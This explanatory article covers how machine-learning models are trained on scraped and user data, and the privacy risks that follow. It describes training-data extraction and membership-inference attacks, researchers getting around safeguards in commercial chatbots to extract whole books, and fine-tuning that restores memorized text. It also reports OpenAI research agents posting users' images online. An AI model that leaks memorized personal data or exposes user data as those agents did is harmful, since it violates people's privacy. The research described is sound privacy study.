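# Data collection and model training in machine learning: privacy, fairness and safety risks, and the rules proposed for them

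## How machine learning turns data into working systems

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program gets its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of from rules written by a programmer. To build a spam filter, developers gather emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and a computer adjusts the filter until its output matches the marks. The largest current systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, train on trillions of words of web text along with books, code and sometimes what their users type. This dependence on data creates problems of privacy, fairness and safety, and lawmakers have responded with rules on both the data and the finished products.

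### Learning from examples

Training produces a model, a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, determine its output for any input. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and a method for lowering it. In the standard method, gradient descent, the computer calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process.

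A model with one parameter can illustrate this. Suppose it predicts the price of a bag of apples by multiplying the weight in kilograms by a parameter *w*. The only training example is a 2 kg bag that cost 6 euros, and training starts from the guess *w* = 1. The model predicts 2 euros, so the squared error, used here as the loss, is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means that raising *w* lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, chosen by the developer, the new value of *w* is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6. The model now predicts 5.20 euros, and the loss is 0.64. A second step brings *w* to 2.92, close to the true price of 3 euros a kilo, which nobody programmed in. The steps have to be small. With a step size of 0.3, the first update would have raised *w* to 5.8 and the loss to about 31.

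Large models use the same procedure with billions or trillions of parameters. Most are neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple connected units, and the parameters are the strengths of the connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an image model whose first layers detect edges and whose deeper layers combine edges into faces. The model learns these features during training because they lower the loss, without anyone programming them.

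A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of about 1.39 on that token, and a probability of one half gives about 0.69. Because the text already contains the right answers, no one has to label it, and almost any writing a developer can copy can serve as training data.

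### Generalization, and fitting single examples

Developers care more about a model's loss on new data than its loss on the training data. A model generalizes if it does well on examples it never trained on, and developers check for this with test data held back from training. The apple model is almost certain to generalize, because its single number can only represent a price per kilo. A model with many parameters can also reach a low training loss by storing the answers to its training examples.

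A well-known experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed how easily networks can memorize their training examples. The researchers took a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories and replaced the labels with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck". With the training settings unchanged, the networks fitted the random labels perfectly but were wrong about new pictures 90 percent of the time, the same as random guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same networks did well on both the training pictures and new ones. So a network that can memorize every example can still learn a general pattern when there is one. Researchers still dispute why. The networks had far more parameters than training examples, and classical theory predicts that such flexible models will fit noise and do badly on new data.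 *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats their good results as a puzzle. The 2016 experiments showed that the obvious explanation, regularization (techniques that discourage needlessly complicated fits), was neither necessary nor sufficient for good results on new data.

Language models, by contrast, are trained on far more data than they have parameters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much such models can store by training them on random strings. Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so anything a model retains about them must be memorized. The amount stored grew with the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per parameter, using a similar method on different models. The figure evidently depends on the set-up,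 but in both experiments capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

Even at the higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, an example Morris and colleagues mention, has only about one bit of storage for every 520 tokens. Such a model cannot hold its training text and has to lower its loss mostly by learning patterns that apply widely. On real text, Morris and colleagues found that models stored individual examples until they were full, and then general patterns began to displace the stored examples. The storage per token is an average, though, and individual passages can differ from it. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *Beyond the Black Box* that text repeated many times in the data is much more likely to be memorized. This kind of memorization can lead a model to repeat someone's personal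 details.

### The data pipeline

The data pipeline consists of the several stages that turn raw data into a working product. Few developers publish all of them, but the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence does. Its *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six language models, along with most of their training data and the code that produced that data.

Developers first build a raw dataset from whatever they can download, license or record. For language models, the main method is web scraping, the automated copying of content from websites, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Other projects need other methods. *Data Governance for the Machine Learning Pipeline*, a chapter in The Turing Way, an open handbook for researchers, points out that getting access to patients' health records is a different job from gathering millions of social media posts.

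Software filters the raw dataset by removing duplicates, harmful material and sometimes email addresses and passwords, then splits what is left into tokens. If someone asks for their material to be removed after a dataset is created, it can be left out of later versions, but copies already in circulation will still contain it.

Pretraining starts with a network whose parameters are random and trains it on the filtered data. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but mostly continues text. This stage uses most of the computing power. The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on another 1.9 trillion of more carefully chosen material that included long documents and records of software agents at work.

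Post-training uses a much smaller amount of targeted data to turn a base model into one that follows instructions. Some of that data consists of demonstrations for the model to imitate. The rest comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model this way, for jobs such as web search and tool use, merged their parameters into one model, and then fine-tuned that model (trained it further on a smaller, chosen dataset) on demonstrations. The demonstrations totalled 330 billion tokens, about 2 percent of the pretraining total. Although post-training uses much less data than pretraining, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this stage, according to Bengio and colleagues.

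Deployment combines the model with a user interface, content filters and connections to other software to make a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system built around several models. Some developers also publish their models' parameters for anyone to download.

Once a system is released, developers use people's ratings and conversations to find faults and to train the next version. People who have never put anything on the web can therefore become a source of training data by using the product.

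### Why developers want more data

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and found that the loss on new text followed a simple rule. It fell as a power of the number of parameters, of the amount of data and of the computing power, provided the other two were not holding it back. For data the rule was

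loss = (constant ÷ number of tokens)^0.095

With an exponent this small, adding data lowers the loss slowly. Doubling the data multiplies the loss by about 0.94, and halving the loss through data alone would take nearly 1,500 times as much text. Scaling is still attractive because the returns are predictable. The trends held over several orders of magnitude, so a developer can fit the curve on small, cheap models and estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

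These exponents are less certain than the trend. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, argue that the formula needs an extra term for the loss that no amount of data can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Fits that omit this term can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. The laws also describe average prediction error and do not forecast any particular skill or harm.

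Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with more computing power should use most of it to train a bigger model and only a little to train on more data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models and found instead that data and parameters should grow in equal proportion, so a model twice the size needs twice the tokens. To test this, they built Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and four times the training data. Chinchilla used the same amount of computing power and clearly outperformed Gopher.

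The resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, gives the cheapest training run for a given loss but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer expecting many users may prefer a small model trained on far more text, because each answer costs less. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 22 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter.

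OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on about 370 billion tokens in 2020. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained on 33 trillion and has 1.6 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, also from 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The research group Epoch AI estimates that language datasets have grown by a factor of 3.7 a year over the long run, but published figures suggest that growth has slowed recently. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3 at 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, more than DeepSeek used a year later. (It also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 150 trillion, but a sister model released the same day at only 23 trillion, so the larger figure is hard to rely on.) Token counts have also become a poorer measure of how much human writing a model was trained on, since other models generated roughly 10 trillion of the K2-Horizon pretraining tokens. *What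 Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited 41 model releases and found that 37 gave the size of the pretraining data but only three adequately described its mix of subjects.

### What the data has made possible

Some of the most useful systems rely on carefully curated data. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules that attach to them. Much of its training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have measured over decades and that specialists check before publication. Researchers can adapt models of this type to find where a small molecule might bind to a protein or to design new ring-shaped molecules, which helps early in the search for a drug.

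Language models are instead trained on as much text as possible, filtered by machine. They write and repair software, and when developers connect them to tools they work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps. K2-Horizon's training, for instance, covers web research, editing office files and customer service. Bengio and colleagues reported that by February 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week.

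### Three kinds of risk

The two routes differ in how much they involve people. A protein structure is not about anybody, while web text is full of names, opinions and illnesses. The legal dividing line is personal data, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines in Chapter I, *General provisions*, as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Names and health records qualify, and so can location data and online identifiers if they can be traced to someone. The definition does not exempt information that is already public. In October 2026 the EU's member states chose to keep the definition in their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend the GDPR, according to *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026). Negotiations on the final text were still to come.

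Privacy risk is the chance that a system exposes or infers facts about people. Fairness risk is the chance that it works worse for some groups or treats them worse. Language models, for example, still do less well in languages that are rare in their training data. Safety risk is the chance that a system causes harm because of what it learned, whether from dangerous material on the web or from examples an attacker planted.

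It matters whether each of these risks grows with more data, larger models or wider use. All three have increased together, so it is easy to blame the wrong one, and they can have opposite effects. Morris and colleagues found that larger models can store more individual examples, whereas larger datasets make it harder to tell whether a typical example was in the training data. Wider use can increase a risk even if the model and its data stay the same. A fault that appears in one answer out of a million reaches few people in a small trial but many in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Limits on data collection would do little about this kind of risk.

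## Where training data comes from and what it contains

The risk of exposing personal information begins with collection, because a model cannot memorize an address that was never in its training data. Developers take most of their text and images from the public web. They also buy or license collections, keep what users type and upload, and have begun to receive data from private accounts and from devices such as smart glasses.

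### Web crawls

A crawler is a program that downloads a web page, finds the links on it and follows them to more pages. Common Crawl, a US nonprofit, has run one since 2008 to build its public archive. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, downloaded within two weeks. About a third of the page addresses were new to the archive. Most of the volume is page code. In compressed form, the full pages take up more than fourteen times as much space as the plain text extracted from them.

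A developer who combines several crawls gets many pages more than once, along with menus, cookie notices and spam. The filtering can be simple. To make C4, an English text dataset, from the crawl of April 2019, Google researchers kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, dropped pages with fewer than three sentences or with any word from a list of obscenities, and deleted repeated passages. This reduced roughly 6 terabytes of English text to about 750 gigabytes. None of these rules targets personal information. Other developers use software to remove email addresses, but it finds only text with a regular format, so it misses information such as a forum post about a neighbour's illness.

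### Personal information in a web-scraped dataset

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool to see what remained after filtering. CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, released in 2023 for training image models. Its curators took Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and extracted each image's address and alt-text, the description that screen readers read aloud. They then downloaded the images, discarded those that software flagged as sexual or toxic, and removed duplicates. They published a table of addresses and captions with a script that downloads the images, so everyone who downloads the dataset scrapes the web again. By the time of the audit, the DataComp datasets had been downloaded more than two million times. The curators intended the collection for academic research, but the table's licence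 permits commercial use.

In April 2025 the auditors downloaded a random 0.1 percent of the collection, 12.8 million entries, using the default settings. They extracted the text inside the images, searched it and the captions for keywords, and ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects names, card numbers and similar details. Presidio often mistook random digits for account numbers, so the auditors manually checked the flagged items and counted only what they could confirm. They then scaled some of the counts up to the whole collection. These totals are lower bounds, because the auditors did not check items the software had not flagged and the text checks covered mainly English.

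The sample contained credit cards with their security codes, driver's licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. The keyword search for résumés and cover letters produced 3,770 images, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. For 168 of them, the auditors found a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page that matched on at least three details, such as job title and graduation year. That implies the full collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of real, findable people. Of the 168, 112 gave a physical address. Some mentioned a disability, a religion or a criminal record, and some gave details of other people, such as a referee's phone number or a child's date of birth.

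The auditors also found 142 entries that linked a full name to a person's sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. Many came from news articles, and some described celebrities. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

Cameras can tag an image file with the time, place and owner's name without the owner knowing, and the download script copies these tags into the dataset. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag. In a subsample, 28.6 percent of these tags gave precise coordinates, and about 6 percent of the images with coordinates also had a full name in their tags. If the rest of the collection resembles the sample, about 29 million of its images have precise coordinates.

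The curators' main privacy safeguard was a face detector, which recorded where it found faces so that the download script could blur them. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the first detector had found none. A manual check confirmed 854 of these as real human faces, and the rest were drawings or false alarms. At that rate, the full collection contains 100 to 119 million images with faces that the script does not blur. Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels, so many would be hard to recognize, but others were clear, and 52 of the 854 came with a name. Users can also switch the blurring off, and the recorded positions then show them where the detected faces are.

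People can search for their own entries in CommonPool and ask for removal, but they first have to suspect that they are in it. People faced a similar burden with LAION-5B, an earlier dataset that overlaps with CommonPool. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible. Its makers withdrew the dataset in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse images in it.

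Deleting the original image helps only partly, because its caption stays in the table. All of the sampled images could be downloaded in 2023, but by April 2025, 21.4 percent could not. In about a fifth of these cases, the server refused permission.

The audit covers one image collection, and a model trained on a dataset that contains a passport will not necessarily reproduce it. But text datasets draw on the same crawls, and the way their developers collect pages would not keep such material out.

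### How site owners try to refuse

Site owners who want to keep crawlers away usually start with robots.txt, a convention from 1994. The owner puts a plain text file of that name at the top level of the site. Each group of lines names a crawler and the parts of the site it should avoid:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

In a robots.txt file, GPTBot refers to the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, a single slash stands for the whole site, and an asterisk covers every crawler without a group of its own. A compliant crawler requests this file first, then skips the addresses listed under its own name, or under the asterisk if it isn't named.

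Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, because a crawler that never reads the file gets the same pages as one that does. Under the 2022 internet standard for the format, its rules "are not a form of access authorization". The download script for CommonPool obeys refusals attached to individual images but ignores robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), cited in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), used a university's web logs to follow 130 crawlers that identified themselves. These crawlers complied less when the rules were stricter, and those for AI search rarely checked the file.

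Robots.txt would leave gaps even if every crawler obeyed it. A new rule does not remove pages that a crawler has already copied. A site owner who blocks OpenAI's GPTBot but not Common Crawl's CCBot still supplies an archive that many developers use. OpenAI conceded in *Approach to data and AI* that many creators do not control the sites where their work appears.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, examined the websites behind C4 and two similar text datasets to measure how quickly owners began using robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. According to *terms.txt* (2026), such restrictions were almost nonexistent in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5 percent of all tokens in the datasets and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4 and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

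More recent figures also depend heavily on whether one counts sites or data. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that about 6 percent of websites disallowed the crawlers that Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic use to answer users' questions, compared with 4 percent that disallowed Google's search crawler. Owners blocked training crawlers more often. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) counted images from the 50 domains that supply the most to one subset of CommonPool. Sites that blocked GPTBot completely held 47 percent of those 11.6 million images, and sites that blocked CCBot held 27 percent. No site that named Google's image-search crawler in its robots.txt file blocked it completely.

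Owners probably treat Google differently because search engines send them visitors. AI answers reduce this benefit. *terms.txt* cites a study of 68,879 Google searches in which people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15 percent when none did. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1 percent. The researchers inferred which searches had shown a summary by running them again later, so the exact gap is uncertain.

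Several newer files are meant to let site owners express more of their preferences. An ai.txt file states permissions for AI use, while llms.txt mainly helps language models navigate a site. Common Crawl found 584,107 llms.txt files in its July 2026 crawl, but a plugin had produced two thirds of them, so the count is weak evidence of what owners want. None of these files is any more binding than robots.txt. *terms.txt* proposes a protocol that would combine consent with payment when software agents visit a site.

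Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, can refuse a crawler's request. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and started a trial of paid crawling. When a crawler requests a page under this scheme, Cloudflare's server returns the status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. If the crawler's operator accepts the price, the crawler repeats the request with its agreement attached and receives the page. The scheme does not stop scrapers that pass as ordinary visitors. Small sites also still face a dilemma that, according to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare itself describes as allowing AI training or becoming harder to find.

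Regulators may give more weight to websites' refusals to be scraped. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the EU's data protection authorities, suggests that developers exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping.

### Licensed and purchased collections

Some website owners block crawlers so that they can sell access. *Web Crawler Restrictions* found that several newspapers, including The Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild and Le Monde, allowed OpenAI's crawlers while disallowing others, and attributed this to licensing agreements. Companies rarely publish the terms, although EU law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. The money goes to Reddit, although its users wrote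 the posts. In May 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that an agreement between its owner, News Corp, and OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

Developers also buy books. A US court found in June 2025 that Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, and had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. The judge ruled that the training was lawful but the pirated library was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Buying or licensing a text can resolve the copyright question without protecting the privacy of the people named in it, such as the witnesses, patients and defendants in a news archive.

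### Chats and uploads

Developers can learn from chatbot conversations what people want from an assistant and where it fails, which they can't learn from web pages. An expert interviewed by the newsletter Big Technology also called the conversations very valuable because they supply fresh human writing. Models can deteriorate when they train repeatedly on AI-generated text, which is becoming more common.

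Most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, September 2026). Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot* compared six chatbots in July 2026. The settings below are for personal accounts.

| Assistant | Trains on chats by default | How to opt out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Under Data Controls, turn off "Improve the model for everyone" |
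| Gemini | Yes | Turn off Gemini Apps Activity, which also ends saved chat history |
| Claude | Only if the user's setting allows it | Under Privacy, turn off the switch for improving Claude |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Under Privacy, turn off "Training on conversation activity" |
| Meta AI | Yes | No simple switch in the US; EU and UK users can file an objection |
| Grok | Yes | Turn it off in Grok, then separately in X's settings for public posts |

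Claude is hard to classify as opt-in or opt-out. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on consumer chats and asked users to choose by 28 September whether to allow it, a deadline it later moved to 8 October. TechCrunch reported at the time that the switch in the pop-up was already set to "on". If users allow training, Anthropic keeps their data for up to five years instead of 30 days.

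An opt-out from training normally applies only going forward. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, new conversations are not used for training once a user has opted out. Models already trained on the old ones do not change. Several assistants also offer temporary or incognito chats, which are not used for training whatever the main setting is. Opt-outs have exceptions, however. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team, even if the user has opted out. Clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button sends Anthropic the whole conversation, which it may also use for training.

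OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft do not train on business customers' data by default, so a question an employee types into a work account can be better protected than the same question typed into a personal one.

### Private accounts

AI assistants can increasingly read a person's email, calendar and files, which makes them more useful. What happens to this material varies in ways few users would guess. Google, for example, lets some subscribers in the US connect Gmail and Google Photos to its AI search. It trains models on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that the search produces from them, though not directly on the inbox or photo library. Google acknowledges that the "summary" of a short email may be the email itself. Human reviewers see some of this material after Google has taken steps to remove personal details. Disconnecting Gmail later does not delete what the search history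 has already saved, and Google can keep training on it until the user deletes it separately.

Anthropic's training data excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies it into the conversation, but includes data the company collects when people use Claude in the Chrome browser. OpenAI announced an optional feature in August 2026 that keeps a record of the apps and websites a person uses, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026).

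An inbox also contains messages from other people. The account owner can agree to connect it, but a friend who wrote to them about a divorce cannot opt out and will probably never learn that the owner has a setting for this.

### Cameras, microphones and other sensors

Some systems need recordings of the physical world. In 2019, Waymo released 1,000 driving scenes for research on self-driving cars. Each scene is 20 seconds long and was recorded by a car with cameras and laser scanners. Anyone who was on the street at the time could be in such footage.

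Phones and glasses now collect similar data from ordinary users. Google said in July 2026 that it would train by default on photos and other material that people upload through Search, unless they opt out. This includes pictures taken with its visual search tool Lens, audio searches and text entered into Google Translate, but not the Google Photos library, according to PhoneArena's *You're helping Google train its AI without even knowing it*. Axios reported that Meta can use some interactions through its smart glasses to personalize content and advertising, which is separate from training. Apple handles what it can on the device and sends harder requests to servers that, the company says, use the data only to answer them. Because Apple collects less data, it learns less about its users and can personalize less.

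### Why consent for one use does not carry over

Developers often defend scraping by saying the information was already public. Hong and colleagues respond with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's concept of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. Someone who sends a résumé to employers expects employers to read it. CommonPool also contains a photograph of a high school student at a queer event, with the student's name in the caption. The student had given the picture to a news site for an article, and probably had not agreed to have their name and sexuality used to train a model.

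A personal detail on an old blog is public but hard to find, a protection legal scholars call practical obscurity. Scraping removes that protection by gathering billions of such details into a dataset that anyone can search. Most of the résumés in the audit with a traceable history had been online since before 2022, when few people could have foreseen this use or agreed to it. Others were posted on image-hosting sites, possibly without their subjects' knowledge.

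The objection has limits. Training on a politician's published speech violates few privacy norms, and requiring fresh consent for every page would rule out web-scale training. California's privacy law, unlike the GDPR, exempts much of what people have made public themselves.

Consent is also weak where companies do ask for it. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its research environment had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites, under unlisted links. An AFP report published by Geo News, *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026), describes the users as having authorized OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, describes them as people who had not opted out. When sharing is the default, both descriptions fit the same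 people, including any who never opened the settings menu. OpenAI had run the images through a privacy filter and could no longer link them to an account, so it presumably could not warn their owners. When AFP asked whether the images showed identifiable people, the company did not say.

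## How models memorize personal data and give it back

Few people will ever search a training dataset, but hundreds of millions use the models trained on one. If a phone number from the dataset survives in a model's parameters, any of those users could receive it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that parameters hold statistical relationships learned from text, rather than storing documents as a hard disk does, and that for some passages these relationships are strong enough for the model to reproduce them. Researchers detect this memorization mainly through extraction, which means getting the model to output the passage.

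### Why training stores single examples

A language model's loss falls whenever the model gives the actual next token a higher probability, whether or not that token follows from a general pattern. Suppose a web page ends with a ten-digit phone number and each digit is one token. A model that has learned only general patterns can't predict the digits, so it gives each one a probability of about one tenth, for a loss of 2.3 per digit, or 23 for the whole phone number. A model that has stored the number can give each digit a probability of 0.99, which reduces the total loss to 0.1.

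Each time a personal detail such as a phone number appears in the training data, gradient descent adjusts the parameters so that the model is slightly more likely to reproduce it. One appearance among trillions of tokens has little effect, and later updates may undo it, but the effects of dozens of appearances add up.

Memorizing one-off examples can also make a model more accurate. Feldman (2019) proved this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* For example, a collection of bird photographs may have a few common species and many rare ones, some of which appear in only one picture. A classifier that fits the label of that picture will probably be right about the next bird of the same species. Fitting a picture of an oddity that will never recur gains nothing, but one example is not enough to tell the two cases apart, so the best policy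 is to fit them all.

Feldman worked through a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of item, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are the only one of their kind. A classifier that fails to fit them has an error rate roughly 7 percentage points above the best achievable. If the items fall into ten equally common classes, the best achievable error rate is about 15 percent. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends this argument, suggesting that models can also combine the rare examples they have stored.

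The proof concerns labels and applies only partly to personal details, because one person's phone number does not help predict anyone else's. But ordinary training cannot separate useful rare examples from useless ones, so the model memorizes some of both.

Feldman also defined a memorization score for each training example. It is the probability that a model trained with the example gets it right, minus the probability that a model trained without it does, estimated by training the model many times each way. If 95 percent of the models trained with a picture label it correctly, against 10 percent of those trained without it, the score is 0.85. Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so researchers prompt a finished model and look at the output.

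### Extraction and membership inference

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model outputs it exactly when prompted with the *k* tokens that come before it in the training data. If the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with those digits, the number is extractable. The usual test is to prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and check whether it outputs the other 50 exactly. The model uses greedy decoding, which means it outputs the most probable token at each step.

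Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, whereas chatbots usually draw the next token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. If one query returns the text with probability *p*, then *n* independent queries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and at least one succeeds with probability

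1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model has a probability *p* = 0.001 of outputting a memorized text on each independent query, the chance that the text appears at least once in *n* = 1,000 queries is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. With 3,000 queries it is 95 percent. A tester who queries the model once will therefore almost certainly miss text that an attacker could probably extract with a script.

Membership inference has a smaller aim, which is to find out whether a given example was in the training data at all. A simple attack checks whether the model's loss on the example is suspiciously low. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) measures success by the attacker's advantage:

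advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of training examples that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other examples that it flags by mistake. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1.

An attack that flags 50 percent of training examples and 5 percent of the rest has an advantage of 0.45. If someone runs it on 10,000 people, only 100 of whom were in the data, it flags 50 of the 100 and 495 of the other 9,900, so a flagged person has only a 9 percent chance of having been in the data. For this reason, *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) treats advantage as unreliable on its own and adds a measure that accounts for how common members are.

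Whether someone's record was in the training data can itself be private. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with one disease, proof that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

### What GPT-2 gave away

Overfitting, meaning a much lower loss on training data than on new data, is enough to make a model vulnerable to these attacks. For years, many researchers assumed that models that did not overfit would not leak their training data. GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, was a good test of this assumption because its loss on the 40 gigabytes of web text it was trained on was only about 10 percent lower than on new text.

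Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 samples to which the model gave unexpectedly high probabilities. OpenAI checked them against the training data and confirmed that 604 appeared there. Most were text such as news headlines, licences and log files, but 46 samples other than news named individuals, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One sample gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

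Some of the text had since disappeared from the web, so the model was one of the few places that still had it. GPT-2 also combined unrelated memorized fragments. One sample described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but identified the killer as a man who had died in a nightclub shooting in 2016.

Repetition in the training data made memorization much more likely. One page in the data listed Reddit links, some of them many times. The largest GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times. The smallest version, which has about a twelfth as many parameters, reproduced none of the links in the same test.

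Two years later the 2022 study put numbers on the pattern, using models of up to 6 billion parameters and their public training set, the Pile. Memorization rose steadily with three things:

- **Model size.** A model ten times larger reproduced a further 19 percent of the test passages.
- **Duplication.** The more often a passage occurred in the data, the more likely the model was to reproduce it.
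- **Prompt length.** The largest model completed 33 percent of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 percent after 450.

Heavily repeated text made up a much larger share of that test set than of the Pile, so these percentages don't apply to typical text. A 6-billion-parameter model was estimated to have memorized at least 1 percent of the Pile as a whole.

### Whole books from commercial models

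Companies put safeguards on their products that these research models lacked. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked the model to continue. Counting only long, nearly word-for-word stretches, they recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. With Claude and GPT-4.1, they first had to get around safeguards.

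These figures cannot be used to rank the four companies, because the researchers used different settings for each model and did not try to find the maximum. The result is also not typical of books. The researchers tried eleven that were still in copyright, mostly ones an earlier study had found heavily memorized in an open model, and most attempts recovered 10 percent or less.

Fine-tuning can make a model output memorized text that it normally doesn't. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of 81 books by 47 authors, none of them used in the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7 percent of a book on average and never more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the models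 reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, with single passages of more than 460 words.

Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone made the models reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well. Machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests that the fine-tuning restored access to text memorized in pretraining and taught the models nothing new about the books. The three models came from different companies but reproduced largely the same books to the same extent (a correlation of at least 0.90).

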